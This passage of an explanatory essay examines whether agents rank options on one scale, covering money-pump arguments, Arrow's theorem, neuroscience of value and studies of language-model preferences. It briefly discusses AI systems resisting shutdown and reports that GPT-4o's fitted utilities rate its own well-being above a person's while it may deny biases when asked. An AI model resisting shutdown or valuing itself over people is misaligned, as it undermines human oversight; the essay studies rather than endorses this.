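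With this rule, you can still swap the $101,000 job for the orchestra, but you can't then take the $100,000 job. The rule also stops the forcing pump. By offer 4 you have turned down the better-paid orchestra place, so you can't accept the worse-paid one and will keep your law job, which makes refusing offer 3 safe. You can't accept offer 2 after refusing offer 1, so refusing offer 1 can lead only to the orchestra or to your original $102,000 job. The orchestra isn't worse than the $101,000 job, and the $102,000 job is better.

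Gustafsson has answered proposals of this kind in an online discussion. He accepts that agents can remember what they turned down, but he thinks they have no reason to care. Once you have given up the $101,000 job, you can't get it back, and the $100,000 job is no worse than the orchestra.

You could also choose a plan before the offers start and stick to it unless you come to prefer something else. Gustafsson grants that this would block his argument if rationality required it, but he again objects that you would have no reason to stick to the plan. Even if you had planned to keep your law job, you wouldn't prefer it to the worse-paid orchestra place at offer 4, so changing your mind would not be irrational.

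He may be right that changing your mind at offer 4 isn't irrational, but keeping to the plan isn't irrational either. Someone who keeps to it never loses money and never chooses against their preferences. People with cyclic preferences, by contrast, can escape a well-designed pump only by refusing something they prefer when it is offered.

The disagreement also depends on what the money pump is meant to show. Thornley points out that philosophers usually want to show that agents are rationally required to have complete preferences, while people who work on AI safety often want to predict that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have them. Even if there is no *reason* to remember what you turned down, an agent that does remember won't be exploited, so the prediction doesn't follow.

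*Small amendment arguments* (Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) concludes that the small-improvement pattern behind these pumps need not make rational choice impossible, and arguably does so only if the underlying ranking is complete. If you were choosing among the two law jobs and the orchestra, for example, you could sensibly pick the $101,000 job or the orchestra, because no available option is better than either. Only someone who insisted that the careers were tied would face the contradiction in the small-improvement argument.

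### A contract over pizza

Incomplete preferences could be unstable even if nobody can exploit them. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, once argued that an agent with incomplete preferences is like a committee whose members each have a veto. The committee accepts a trade only if no member objects, so no series of trades can leave it worse off. A colleague persuaded him that this was too optimistic, and in 2023 he and David Lorell argued that the members have a reason to sign a contract that completes the committee's preferences.

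Wentworth and Lorell give the example of sharing a pizza. Wentworth prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. Lorell prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can be stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni.

Suppose that over 100 evenings they start with mushroom on 50 and anchovy on 50, and get at most one offer an evening. On 10 of the mushroom evenings someone offers them anchovy, and on 20 of the anchovy evenings someone offers them pepperoni. With both vetoes in place, they never swap. If they both gave up their vetoes, they would have mushroom on 40 evenings, anchovy on 40 and pepperoni on 20. Lorell might object, because he would have anchovy on 10 fewer evenings.

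They can solve the problem by tossing a coin when they sign the contract. Wentworth gives up his veto for certain, and Lorell gives up his only if the coin lands heads. On average, they have mushroom 40 times, anchovy 50 times and pepperoni 10 times. The only change is that 10 evenings of mushroom become evenings of pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom. If the coin lands heads, they also have a complete ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last.

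Wentworth and Lorell think this works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. They conclude that an agent with such gaps would choose to bind or modify itself until its preferences were complete. They don't claim a rigorous proof, and they point out that the contract may fail if the members disagree about which offers are likely.

Thornley replied that they had considered only one way for an agent with incomplete preferences to choose, which is to judge each swap separately and refuse it if any member objects. He proposed that the agent instead compare whole sequences of swaps, reject any sequence if another available one is at least as good for every member and better for at least one, and choose freely among the rest. An agent that knows it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni won't keep the mushroom, even without a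 contract or a complete ranking.

Thornley thinks the agent has no motive to change if it doesn't look ahead. It has missed the pepperoni only in the way you miss a fortune by not buying a lottery ticket that turns out to win. He has a practical interest in the question because he hopes incomplete preferences could make it easier to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down.

Wentworth answered that an agent can look ahead without knowing which offers it will get. This is a good objection to comparing sequences of swaps, because no sequence on any one of the 100 evenings leads from mushroom to pepperoni. But Thornley could let the agent compare policies, which specify how it will respond to each possible offer. The policy of always accepting anchovy for mushroom, and accepting pepperoni for anchovy half the time, is better on average for both members than refusing every offer.

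An agent that chose one policy for its whole life in this way would look much like one with complete preferences. By the result that Aumann claimed and later corrected, any policy it can't improve on for everyone also maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities, provided there are finitely many members and the agent can randomise. So Wentworth and Lorell are right that one number could describe its choices. But several policies may be equally acceptable, each with different weights, and the agent had no reason to prefer the weights it ended up with. It would have created an exchange rate, as the parent who moved for work may have done, and it could create a different one if it faced an offer its policy didn't cover.

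Thornley admits that an agent with a gap in its preferences may not object to filling it, because whichever option it comes to prefer is one it was already willing to choose. Its preferences might therefore become complete over time even if it gained nothing from the change, which would be a problem for anyone relying on the gap to keep an AI system safe.

### A dollar in one of two boxes

Incomplete preferences also cause trouble when there are no trades. Caspar Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010) describes the problem. Suppose you can have a painting or a violin. You have no preference between them, and adding a dollar to either wouldn't change that. A fair coin decides which prize goes into the left box and which into the right, and you can't see inside. Someone then puts a dollar in the right box. The question is whether rationality requires you to take that box.

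There is a simple argument that you must choose the right box. Before anyone added the dollar, each box gave you a 50% chance of the painting and a 50% chance of the violin, so they were equally good. The dollar makes the right box better however the coin landed, so the right box is now better than the left.

But suppose the painting is on the left. Your choice is then between the painting and the violin with a dollar. If the violin is on the left, your choice is between the violin and the painting with a dollar. You have no preference in either case, so if you could see inside the boxes, you would be free to take the left one whatever you saw. It would be strange to lose that freedom because the lids are closed.

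The two arguments depend on different principles:

- Options that give the same chances of the same prizes are equally good, so an improvement to one of them makes it better than the other.
- You may choose an option if, however things turn out, it is no worse than the alternative.

These principles don't conflict in this case for someone with complete preferences. If the prizes are tied, the dollar makes the right box better however the coin landed. If the painting is better than the violin by more than a dollar, the left box is better when it holds the painting and worse when it holds the violin, so the second principle doesn't apply. Someone who thinks both principles are obviously true can therefore use Hare's case to argue for completeness.

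Hare thinks you should take the dollar. Roughly, he holds that one option is better than another if it has higher expected utility on every way of filling the gaps in your preferences. Suppose one utility function gives the painting 10 and the violin 20, another gives the painting 20 and the violin 10, and both give the dollar 1. The left box is worth 15 and the right box 16 on both functions. Anyone who accepts the independence axiom and represents incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions, as Dubra and colleagues do, will agree with him.

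Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield disagree in *Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences* (2014). They think decision theory should guide people with incomplete preferences, since such preferences are common, and that any theory that does so should include a version of the second principle, which they call Competitiveness. On their view you may take either box, so they have to reject the first principle. They can say that the boxes were never equally good, even without the dollar, because whichever way the coin landed you would have been comparing a painting with a violin.

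Repeating the choice makes Hare's answer look better. Suppose you make it 10,000 times with new paintings and violins. You get $10,000 more if you always take the right box than if you always take the left. The number of paintings you get would typically differ by only about 100 between the two policies, so you would gain about $100 for each painting you get instead of a violin, or vice versa. This figure rises without limit as the rounds increase, and at some point always taking the right box is clearly the better policy.

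But Bales, Cohen and Handfield can accept this, because taking the left box in a long series would almost certainly leave you with a worse collection overall. They only have to claim that you may leave the dollar once, which is easier to defend because the prize you get is no worse than the one you gave up.

### When three criteria go round in a circle

An agent without a common scale might hope to fill the gaps in its preferences by counting how many criteria favour each option. Suppose you are choosing between three flats and have scored each out of 10:

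| Flat | Price | Quiet | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Basement | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Cottage | 2 | 6 | 7 |

The attic beats the basement on price and location. The basement beats the cottage on price and quiet. The cottage beats the attic on quiet and location. If you prefer whichever home wins on more criteria, your preferences form a cycle.

Unlike a gap, this circle exposes you to a forcing money pump. Suppose you have the attic, and a letting agent offers to leave you alone for £20. If you refuse, he will offer to swap your attic for the basement, and if you refuse that, for the cottage. You would accept the cottage, because you prefer it to the attic. Knowing this, you would accept the basement, because you prefer it to the cottage. So if you refused to pay, you would end up in the basement. As long as you prefer the attic to the basement by more than £20, you will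 pay to keep a flat you could have kept for nothing. You could avoid this by planning to refuse every offer, but you would then have to turn down the cottage even though you prefer it to the attic.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is not just a defect of counting criteria. His theorem is about combining voters' rankings into one for society, but it applies equally to an agent's criteria. If there are at least three options and finitely many criteria, no method of combining the criteria's rankings meets all of these conditions:

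- It works whatever the rankings are.
- The overall ranking is complete and transitive.
- If X ranks above Y on every criterion, X ranks above Y overall.
- How X and Y compare overall depends only on which of them ranks higher on each criterion.
- No criterion is a dictator, meaning one whose preference between two options always prevails.

A common scale relaxes the fourth condition, because it lets you consider how far apart X and Y are on each criterion. If a point is worth the same on all three criteria, the attic's total is 17, the basement's is 21 and the cottage's is 15. The basement now beats the attic, because its lead of 6 on quiet outweighs the attic's leads of 1 on price and 1 on location. Suppose the basement scored only 4 for quiet and the cottage 3.5. The flats would still rank in the same order on every criterion, but the attic would beat the basement 17 to 16.

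Scores for each criterion aren't enough without a common unit. If you had marked quiet out of 1 instead of out of 10, the attic would have beaten the basement by 14.3 to 12.9. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds even if the scores measure the gaps within each criterion, as long as nothing fixes how a gap on one criterion compares with a gap on another.

One could also question whether the method has to work for every possible set of rankings. In 2011, the philosopher Samir Okasha applied Arrow's theorem to scientists choosing between theories by criteria such as accuracy and simplicity. Michael Morreau replied that a theory's simplicity is fixed, unlike a voter's opinion, so a method for choosing between given theories doesn't have to cover every possible ranking by simplicity. The same applies to ranking particular flats by price. But this only helps if the rankings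 you actually face don't form a circle, and the rankings of the three flats do.

Lexical priority satisfies every condition except the last, because the criterion that comes first is a dictator. Dominance has no dictator and fails only completeness. It leaves all three flats unranked, so you can take any of them. The letting agent can't make you pay £20 for the attic if you remember what you have turned down.

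## Do people and animals choose by one internal scale?

Money-pump arguments are about what rational agents should be like. They don't show whether real animals and people have one scale for all their motives, so biologists, neuroscientists and psychologists have looked for evidence.

### One body for every motive

A bird that is hungry and thirsty can't eat and drink at the same time. In 1975 David McFarland and Richard Sibly argued from such facts that an animal must compare its motives in a common currency. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, says that people sometimes call this the "final common path" argument. All the bird's motives act through the same muscles, so something must determine which motive controls them. According to the argument, hunger and thirst can't compete for that control unless their strengths are on the same scale.

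But motives can take turns without anything comparing them. A traffic light on a timer lets cars from two roads take turns without measuring how urgent each trip is. Spurrett gives the example of a giant sea slug that eats almost any animal matter it runs into, including other sea slugs. While laying eggs, it releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving, so it doesn't eat them. Egg-laying takes priority over feeding, although nothing in the slug represents the value of either.

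A fixed override is less useful to an animal that should take bigger risks the hungrier it gets. This animal needs some way to weigh hunger against danger, but it could use a separate rule for each pair of motives. With ten motives, it would need 45 rules, but only ten conversions if it used a common currency. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, makes a similar point about complexity, and adds that an animal without a currency would struggle to adjust its trade-offs when, say, a food stops being nourishing.

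Separate rules might also show up in behaviour. Suppose an animal will always give up 2 pellets of food for a sip of water, and 3 sips of water for a minute of warmth. If it has one currency, it should give up 6 pellets for a minute of warmth, but if it has separate rules, it might give up 4 or 10.

Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover found something close to this kind of consistency in the 1990s, when they let rats choose between things to taste and electrical stimulation of the brain. According to Spurrett, the rats valued a combination of the two at roughly the sum of its parts, and Shizgal and Conover inferred that the rats represented both on a single dimension. This is good evidence that a rat's brain somehow adds these two rewards together, but weaker evidence about safety, company or anything else that rats want.

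Consistent choices can also come from a process that never works out what the options are worth. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) describes how honeybees choose a new home. Sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, such as size and shelter from the wind, but each scout checks only three or four of them, and not very accurately. Scouts that find a good enough site advertise it, racing scouts from other sites to attract supporters.

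Better sites tend to get more supporters, but the number also depends on when the scouts found the site and what else they found. The count decides one swarm's choice, but it isn't a fixed value that the site would carry into another choice. The same hollow tree might have 40 supporters in one swarm and 150 in another.

### Food, money and faces in the scanner

Spurrett distinguishes currencies that describe the pattern in an agent's choices from currencies that the agent's brain uses to choose. The claim that agents choose as if they used a single scale requires only the first kind, but neuroscientists have mostly looked for the second.

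Many studies of how people choose use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. In a typical experiment, volunteers choose between goods while in a scanner. The researchers estimate from these choices how much each good is worth to each person, then look for places in the brain where activity rises with that estimate. Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, pooled recent studies of this kind. They concluded that one region low at the front of the brain, above the eyes, represents the value of nearly every type of reward on a common scale. This region consists of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the orbitofrontal cortex.

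The blog post *where our brain computes value* (2009) describes an experiment in which people made real decisions about buying food, other consumer goods and monetary gambles. Activity in a single brain area tracked how much they valued all three. Walasek and Brown mention another study in which activity in this area tracked the rate at which people traded money for the sight of attractive faces. Sripada also relies on *The Valuation System*, a meta-analysis of 206 fMRI studies.

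Overlap on a brain scan is weaker evidence for a single scale than it looks, because each point in the image averages over a huge number of neurons. One group could respond to food and another in the same place to money. McNamee, Rangel and O'Doherty (2013), in *Category-dependent and category-independent goal-value codes in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, therefore studied patterns of activity. Some patterns reflected value across categories of goods, while others reflected it for only one category.

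In *Common Sense in Choice*, Shuster and Levy (2018) trained a classifier on brain activity recorded while people looked at lotteries on a screen. The classifier could then estimate how much people valued lotteries that they only heard described. This is evidence that the brain uses a common value signal for options it sees and options it hears about. But people were choosing lotteries in both cases, so the result doesn't show that the same signal covers goods as different as friendship and money.

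*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* summarises experiments in which researchers used electrodes to record neurons in monkeys choosing between juices. The researchers inferred the juices' relative values from the monkeys' choices. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded to the value of a particular juice on offer, some to the value of the chosen juice, and others to the chosen juice's identity. Suitable electrical stimulation of the region could bias the monkeys' choices.

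### What else rises and falls with value

Hayden and Niv use "value" to mean a number that an option has by itself, on a single scale that covers every kind of good. They think most of the neural evidence could also be explained without value in this sense.

In a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons in monkeys responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, but strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think these neurons may have been recording the monkey's preference between the two rewards. A defender of value signals can reply that neurons may rescale their responses to the rewards on offer because their firing rates are limited. Some later studies also found more stable responses. But if the scale keeps changing, we still can't tell how much the reward is worth from the response.

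Another problem is that only some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex fire more for better options. Some fire less, and most show no relation to value. If an experiment uses three juices and the monkey likes apple best, a neuron that responds to apple juice will look like one that responds to value.

*Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) describes evidence that is harder to explain this way. Some neurons respond to an odour that an animal associates with a certain juice, and they respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. The odour still goes with the same juice, but the animal no longer wants it. However, the animal probably also pays less attention to the odour, and Hayden and Niv say attention is one of many things researchers can mistake for value.

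Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. A monkey would learn that each of two pictures means 0.05 ml of juice, and that a third means 0.10 ml. If the neurons represent amounts of value, they should respond to the first two pictures together, a pairing the monkey has never seen, as they do to the third picture alone. In 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tried this. Even a positive result would not establish a common currency, because a monkey could add up millilitres of juice without being able to compare juice with anything else on one scale. Recording from neurons during a choice between two different kinds of reward, like Shizgal and Conover's, would test for a common currency more directly.

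Researchers have also switched off parts of the orbitofrontal cortex. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports no effect from inactivating the medial part. In *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) say that animals don't need the region for simple choices between things whose value they have already experienced. They think it may represent the structure of a task instead. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), however, conclude that the region contributes to comparing values.

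These conflicting results are better evidence about the orbitofrontal cortex than about the common currency. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* lists several other regions that represent subjective value, so an animal might choose normally after losing one of them.

### Learning what to do

Hayden and Niv suggest that brains often learn which action to take without learning what each action is worth. Suppose four levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Some reinforcement-learning programs store only a tendency to pull each lever, and after enough practice the tendencies might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The program then makes the best choice every time, but you couldn't tell from its tendencies that the fourth lever is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

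People sometimes behave as if they had learned this way. In a study by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options paid a reward more often, and which of another two brought a punishment less often. They then had to choose between the worse option of the first pair, which sometimes rewarded them, and the better option of the second, which sometimes punished them. They tended to choose the one that sometimes punished them. This is strange if they were comparing values, but it makes sense if they had learned to pick one option in each pair and avoid the other.

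Sripada replies that programs like this still use a common currency while they are learning. The program needs a signal of how well each action turned out, and if its rewards include both food and safety, that signal must combine them. It may no longer need the signal after learning, just as a commuter who once timed several routes to work may now take the fastest without remembering the times. Hayden and Niv partly agree, accepting that reinforcement learning presupposes a common currency for rewards in this sense.

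But brains may not learn from a single reward signal. Vamplew and colleagues hold that evolution has produced organisms with several objectives and several learning systems. Sripada accepts that there are several learning systems but argues that the brain can still use one currency to decide which to follow. He cites experiments by Wouter Kool and colleagues in which people relied more on careful planning when the stakes were higher, but only in tasks where planning improved their results.

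A currency for choosing between ways of thinking is much narrower than a currency for everything. You could know that another hour spent comparing careers in law and music isn't worth the effort and still be unable to rank them. Sripada also concedes that people often use shortcuts that don't compare the overall value of the options, though he thinks they learn which shortcut to use from how well each has worked. Because value could play a role at so many points, his view is hard to refute. He does say that it would count against his view if there were strong evidence that most of the mechanisms he describes work in some other way.

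### One consideration at a time

Walasek and Brown think that people choose by whichever covering consideration matters at the time, and that no further scale unites them. You might prefer sorbet to chips when you are thirsty and chips to sorbet when you are hungry, without any exchange rate between thirst and hunger. When two considerations matter at once, you can go by one of them or count how many favour each option. Either way, you need to know only how the options rank on each consideration, not how far apart they are.

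Walasek and Brown cite experiments in which the price people would pay to avoid pain depended heavily on how much money they had. A single scale could explain some of this effect, since an extra pound matters less to someone who has more money. But Walasek and Brown think people would be much more consistent if they could convert both pain and money into a common currency.

Their theory also predicts that preferences can reverse. Suppose three flats rank as follows on seven criteria:

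| Criteria | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, facilities, lighting | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 |
| Rent, parking | Flat 2 | Flat 3 | Flat 1 |
| Size, decoration | Flat 3 | Flat 1 | Flat 2 |

Flat 1 comes first on three criteria and the others on two each. It also has the best average rank. But if someone else takes Flat 2, Flat 3 beats Flat 1 on four criteria out of seven. Someone who counts wins will therefore switch from Flat 1 to Flat 3 because a flat they didn't want is no longer available. (Arrow's theorem implies that no method based only on ranks avoids all such trouble.)

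Sripada argues that one scale can also explain why people reverse their preferences when the alternatives change. Suppose employers are evenly divided between Ann, who has the better personality, and Ben, who has the better work ethic. If Amy, who is very similar to Ann, also applies, about half the employers still choose Ben, but only about a quarter now choose Ann.

Sripada explains this with decision field theory, a model in which attention moves at random between criteria. Candidates gain or lose points according to how they compare on the criterion receiving attention, and the first to reach a threshold gets the job. Ben wins when attention happens to fall mostly on work ethic, while Ann and Amy share the wins when it falls mostly on personality. The model has a single scale because points from every criterion are added into one total for each candidate, but it still produces inconsistent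 choices.

Walasek and Brown can explain the same figures by supposing that half the employers choose by personality and half by work ethic. We could tell the accounts apart by making Ben's work ethic much better still. In decision field theory, he would then gain points faster and should be chosen more often, but if only ranks matter, that should not change, because he was already first.

People will usually accept a slightly higher rent for a much bigger flat, and they couldn't do this reliably if they ignored the size of the differences. Walasek and Brown mention a rule, studied by Piantadosi and Hayden, that takes account of size: people choose by the criterion on which the options differ most. With two options and two criteria, this always leads to the option with the higher total score. If one flat leads by 6 on quiet and the other by 1 on price, the first wins by either method, so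 we can't tell from such choices whether people add up the scores or look only at the biggest difference.

However, the neuroscientist Camillo Padoa-Schioppa pointed out that this rule fails for qualitatively different goods. We need a common unit for quiet and price to say that flats differ more in one than in the other. Walasek and Brown take his remark to show that incommensurable goods are awkward for economic models of the brain, but the remark is at least as awkward for them, because a rule needs something like a common unit to respond sensibly to the size of differences.

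Hayden and Niv report that people in experiments tend to compare all the options on one criterion before looking up information on the next. This suggests that people don't work out one option's total value before looking at another. The finding is consistent with decision field theory, in which people also compare options one criterion at a time.

### A child's life and a million dollars

Walasek and Brown limit their theory to everyday choices and set aside goods that people think nobody should buy or sell. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied choices about such goods, which he called taboo trade-offs. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. In another version, the administrator had to choose which of two sick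 boys would get the only available liver.

People thought better of the administrator if he found the choice between the two boys difficult and took a long time over it. When the choice was between a boy and the money, they thought worse of him for taking a long time, even if he saved the boy.

This fits Raz's view that some relationships and commitments require us to refuse certain comparisons. It also fits a single scale on which a child's life is worth far more than a million dollars. Nobody needs long to choose between a car and an orange, so an administrator who hesitates between the child's life and the money seems to think they are close in value. People also approved of hesitation over the two boys, whose lives are surely the same kind of good. How people feel about hesitation is therefore a poor guide to whether two values share a scale.

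The people in Tetlock's experiment were also judging somebody else. They may have been asking what sort of person would think about the money, so we can't infer from their judgments whether they could have ranked the options themselves.

People accept some risks to life for other goods. The psychologist Jonathan Baron, whom Walasek and Brown discuss, imagines a pregnant woman who needs treatment for a dangerous brain infection. The treatment raises her risk of miscarriage by one in 100,000, and he expects she would take it without hesitation. Baron concludes that she can trade one value against the other. Walasek and Brown answer that a simple rule such as "ignore tiny risks" could produce the same choice. We would learn more by raising the risk gradually to see whether the point at which she refused depended on how dangerous the infection was.

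### From how we choose to what is worth choosing

A brain signal that tracked the strength of every human motive would help neuroscientists understand how people choose, but a smoker's brain might still rank a cigarette above a healthier old age, however precise the scale. The signal might not even measure enjoyment. Spurrett reports that most brain scientists who study the matter now think wanting and liking depend on different processes, and that only wanting could explain behaviour as following one scale. Bentham's calculus requires a measure of pleasure, which a measure of wanting wouldn't provide.

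Values could share a scale even if there is no such signal. People are bad at judging which of two oddly shaped fields is larger, and may go by length alone, but the fields still have exact areas.

Findings about mechanism matter more when an argument starts from people's choices or judgements. If the parent who moved for work happened to be thinking about money on the day of the decision, the choice doesn't reveal a stable exchange rate between money and time with the children. If the brain compares careers on one scale but with a lot of noise, that would support Regan's suggestion that we are just unsure whether law or music is better. But it would explain only why the careers seem unranked to us, and they might really be unranked.

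We can't learn what is worth wanting from evolution. Biologists can compare behaviours by their effects on fitness, but animals will work for sweeteners that contain no calories, and people use contraception. Someone who wants two children rather than eight isn't mistaken about what matters just because having eight would leave more descendants.

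## Do language models rank outcomes on one scale?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are convenient for testing theories of preference because they can answer the same question thousands of times. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that a single utility scale fits the choices of larger models surprisingly well. Several 2026 studies challenge or qualify that conclusion.

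### From forced choices to exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options.

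Models don't always give the same answer, so the researchers assumed that each outcome's utility varies at random around an average. If outcome *x* has average μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*), which measures how widely its utility varies, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ is the function that gives probabilities for a bell curve. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. A computer looks for the averages and variances that best match the actual choices.

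The formula fitted the preferences of larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, and the utilities of lotteries were closer to their expected utilities. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve *a* ln *N* + *b* to the utility of *N* units of each good to find exchange rates between goods. The results implied that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it assigned more utility to its own well-being than to that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny favouring any country's people if asked directly.

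These exchange rates depend on the curves as well as the choices. If *N* apples are worth ln *N* and *N* oranges are worth 0.5 ln *N*, then one apple is worth one orange, but four apples are worth 16 oranges. The exchange rate is the same at every quantity only if the curves have the same slope.

### What a forced choice hides

Mazeika and colleagues find that larger models are more decisive, and treat this as a sign that the models' preferences are becoming complete. But a model that may answer only "A" or "B" has to pick one even if it has no ranking of the two.

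When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues think that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference, so they count such answers as a 50–50 split, which makes their formula fit much better.

An unranked pair could produce the same answers. To distinguish it from a tie, we need a small improvement, like the lawyer's pay rise. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100 and at $3,500, the pair would look unranked. The changes to $1,000 and $10,000 are too big to settle this. Even a small change might not settle it, because the model may be unable to detect small differences in value, as Regan suggested about people.

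The formula can also closely fit choices between options that the model hasn't ranked against each other. Suppose a model always picks a law job with a pay rise over the same job without one, but picks roughly at random between either job and a career in music. We can give the two law jobs averages of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.04, and give music an average of 0 and a variance of 100. The formula then predicts that the model will pick the better-paid law job over the other almost every time but over music only 54% of the time, and will pick the worse-paid job over music half the time. These predictions closely match the model's choices and place all three options on one scale, even though the model never ranked music against law.

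### Stochastic transitivity

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, test for a single scale using a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model chooses X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time. It must then choose X over Z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. If the rates are 80% and 70%, it must choose X over Z at least 80% of the time. (Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that it choose X over Z at least half the time.)

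A single scale guarantees the strong condition if every option's utility has the same amount of independent random noise. The gap between X and Z is then at least as big as the gap between X and Y or between Y and Z, and a bigger gap means a more reliable choice. The choices between the law jobs and music violate the condition. The better-paid job beats the other job almost every time, and the other job beats music half the time, so the better-paid job should beat music almost every time, but it does so only 54% of the time. A model can therefore fail the test because its choices show the pattern in the small-improvement argument.

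Chawla and colleagues tested seven fairly small models on four tasks of 50 items each. The models had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, which of two American cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four versions of the instructions.

The researchers then simulated how often a single ranking with random noise would appear to break the condition by chance. The models' violations were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case, and remained larger within each version of the instructions and each order. GPT-OSS 20B's preferences formed a cycle. It tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

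Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering with independent and identically distributed noise explains these choices. They count the formula from *Utility Engineering* among the theories they test. But that formula gives each outcome its own variance, so it can violate strong stochastic transitivity, as the example of law and music does. It can't produce a cycle like the one with the athlete, but Mazeika and colleagues had found that cycles were rare only in the largest models.

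### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model has several rankings of outcomes and draws one at random each time it answers. They allowed up to five rankings, each with its own noise. In most cases, this approach predicted choices on held-back pairs at least as well as a single ranking did.

They also estimated an effective number of rankings, in which rarely used rankings count for less. For the self-driving car dilemmas, the number was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, 3.9 for GPT-OSS 20B and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. For people's answers to the same dilemmas, it was 2.6. The most common human ranking, with a weight of 59%, protected children and pregnant women. Another, with a weight of 26%, protected doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women.

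The factual tasks gave similar results, so this may not be evidence of plural values. For cities ranked by population, OLMo 3 7B's effective number of rankings was 4.9. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the country's 19th largest city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Having several values wouldn't explain this inconsistency about population, and Chawla and colleagues call it structured confusion.

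Having several rankings also can't explain all the violations. Gemma 4 31B had only one ranking for the self-driving car, yet its violations exceeded chance by more than those of GPT-OSS 20B, which had nearly four. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate multiple rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons. Their method for finding the rankings also doesn't account for question wording or option order, so some of the rankings may reflect these.

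### An order created by averaging

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was morally worse. The wrongs were of seven kinds: physical cruelty, emotional cruelty, unfairness, restricting someone's freedom, disrespect for authority, disloyalty and degrading acts. The researchers used six sets of examples, from more to less severe, and presented each set in two orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of estimating it from repeated answers.

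In 36 of the 60 sets, the options the model favoured in each pair fit a single ranking. Picking at random in every pair would produce a consistent ranking of seven wrongs only about once in 400 attempts. But the model followed its ranking at least 90% of the time for every pair in only 8 sets.

Only 13 sets fitted a mixture of rankings, but a model can fail this test even when its favoured options form a perfect ranking. Suppose a model always picks X over Y and Y over Z. Every ranking in the mixture must then put X above Z, so the model must always pick X over Z. If it does so only 80% of the time, it fails. Chawla and colleagues required a mixture only to predict choices well, not to reproduce every probability.

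Changing which wrong came first altered the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical cruelty moved from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad.

Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking and also fitted a mixture. Their rankings were nearly identical, with physical cruelty the worst and disloyalty the least bad, but they didn't match the rankings in the individual sets. Suppose a model makes these choices:

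| Choice | First order | Reverse order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Y over Z | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| X over Z | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first order, the model favours X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. In the reverse order, all three preferences reverse. Averaging the two orders puts X above Y and Y above Z, although the model had no consistent ranking in either order.

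Averaging is reasonable if a model simply tends to answer "A" whatever the options are, because it removes that bias. But afterwards we can't tell whether we removed a bias or combined two conflicting sets of choices. The shared ranking may also reflect how serious the examples were, which is a simpler explanation than moral principles. In every set, people had rated the examples of physical cruelty as more serious than the examples of disloyalty.

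The models had to answer without any reasoning beforehand, so they might be more consistent if they could think first.

### Why a good fit can fail the test

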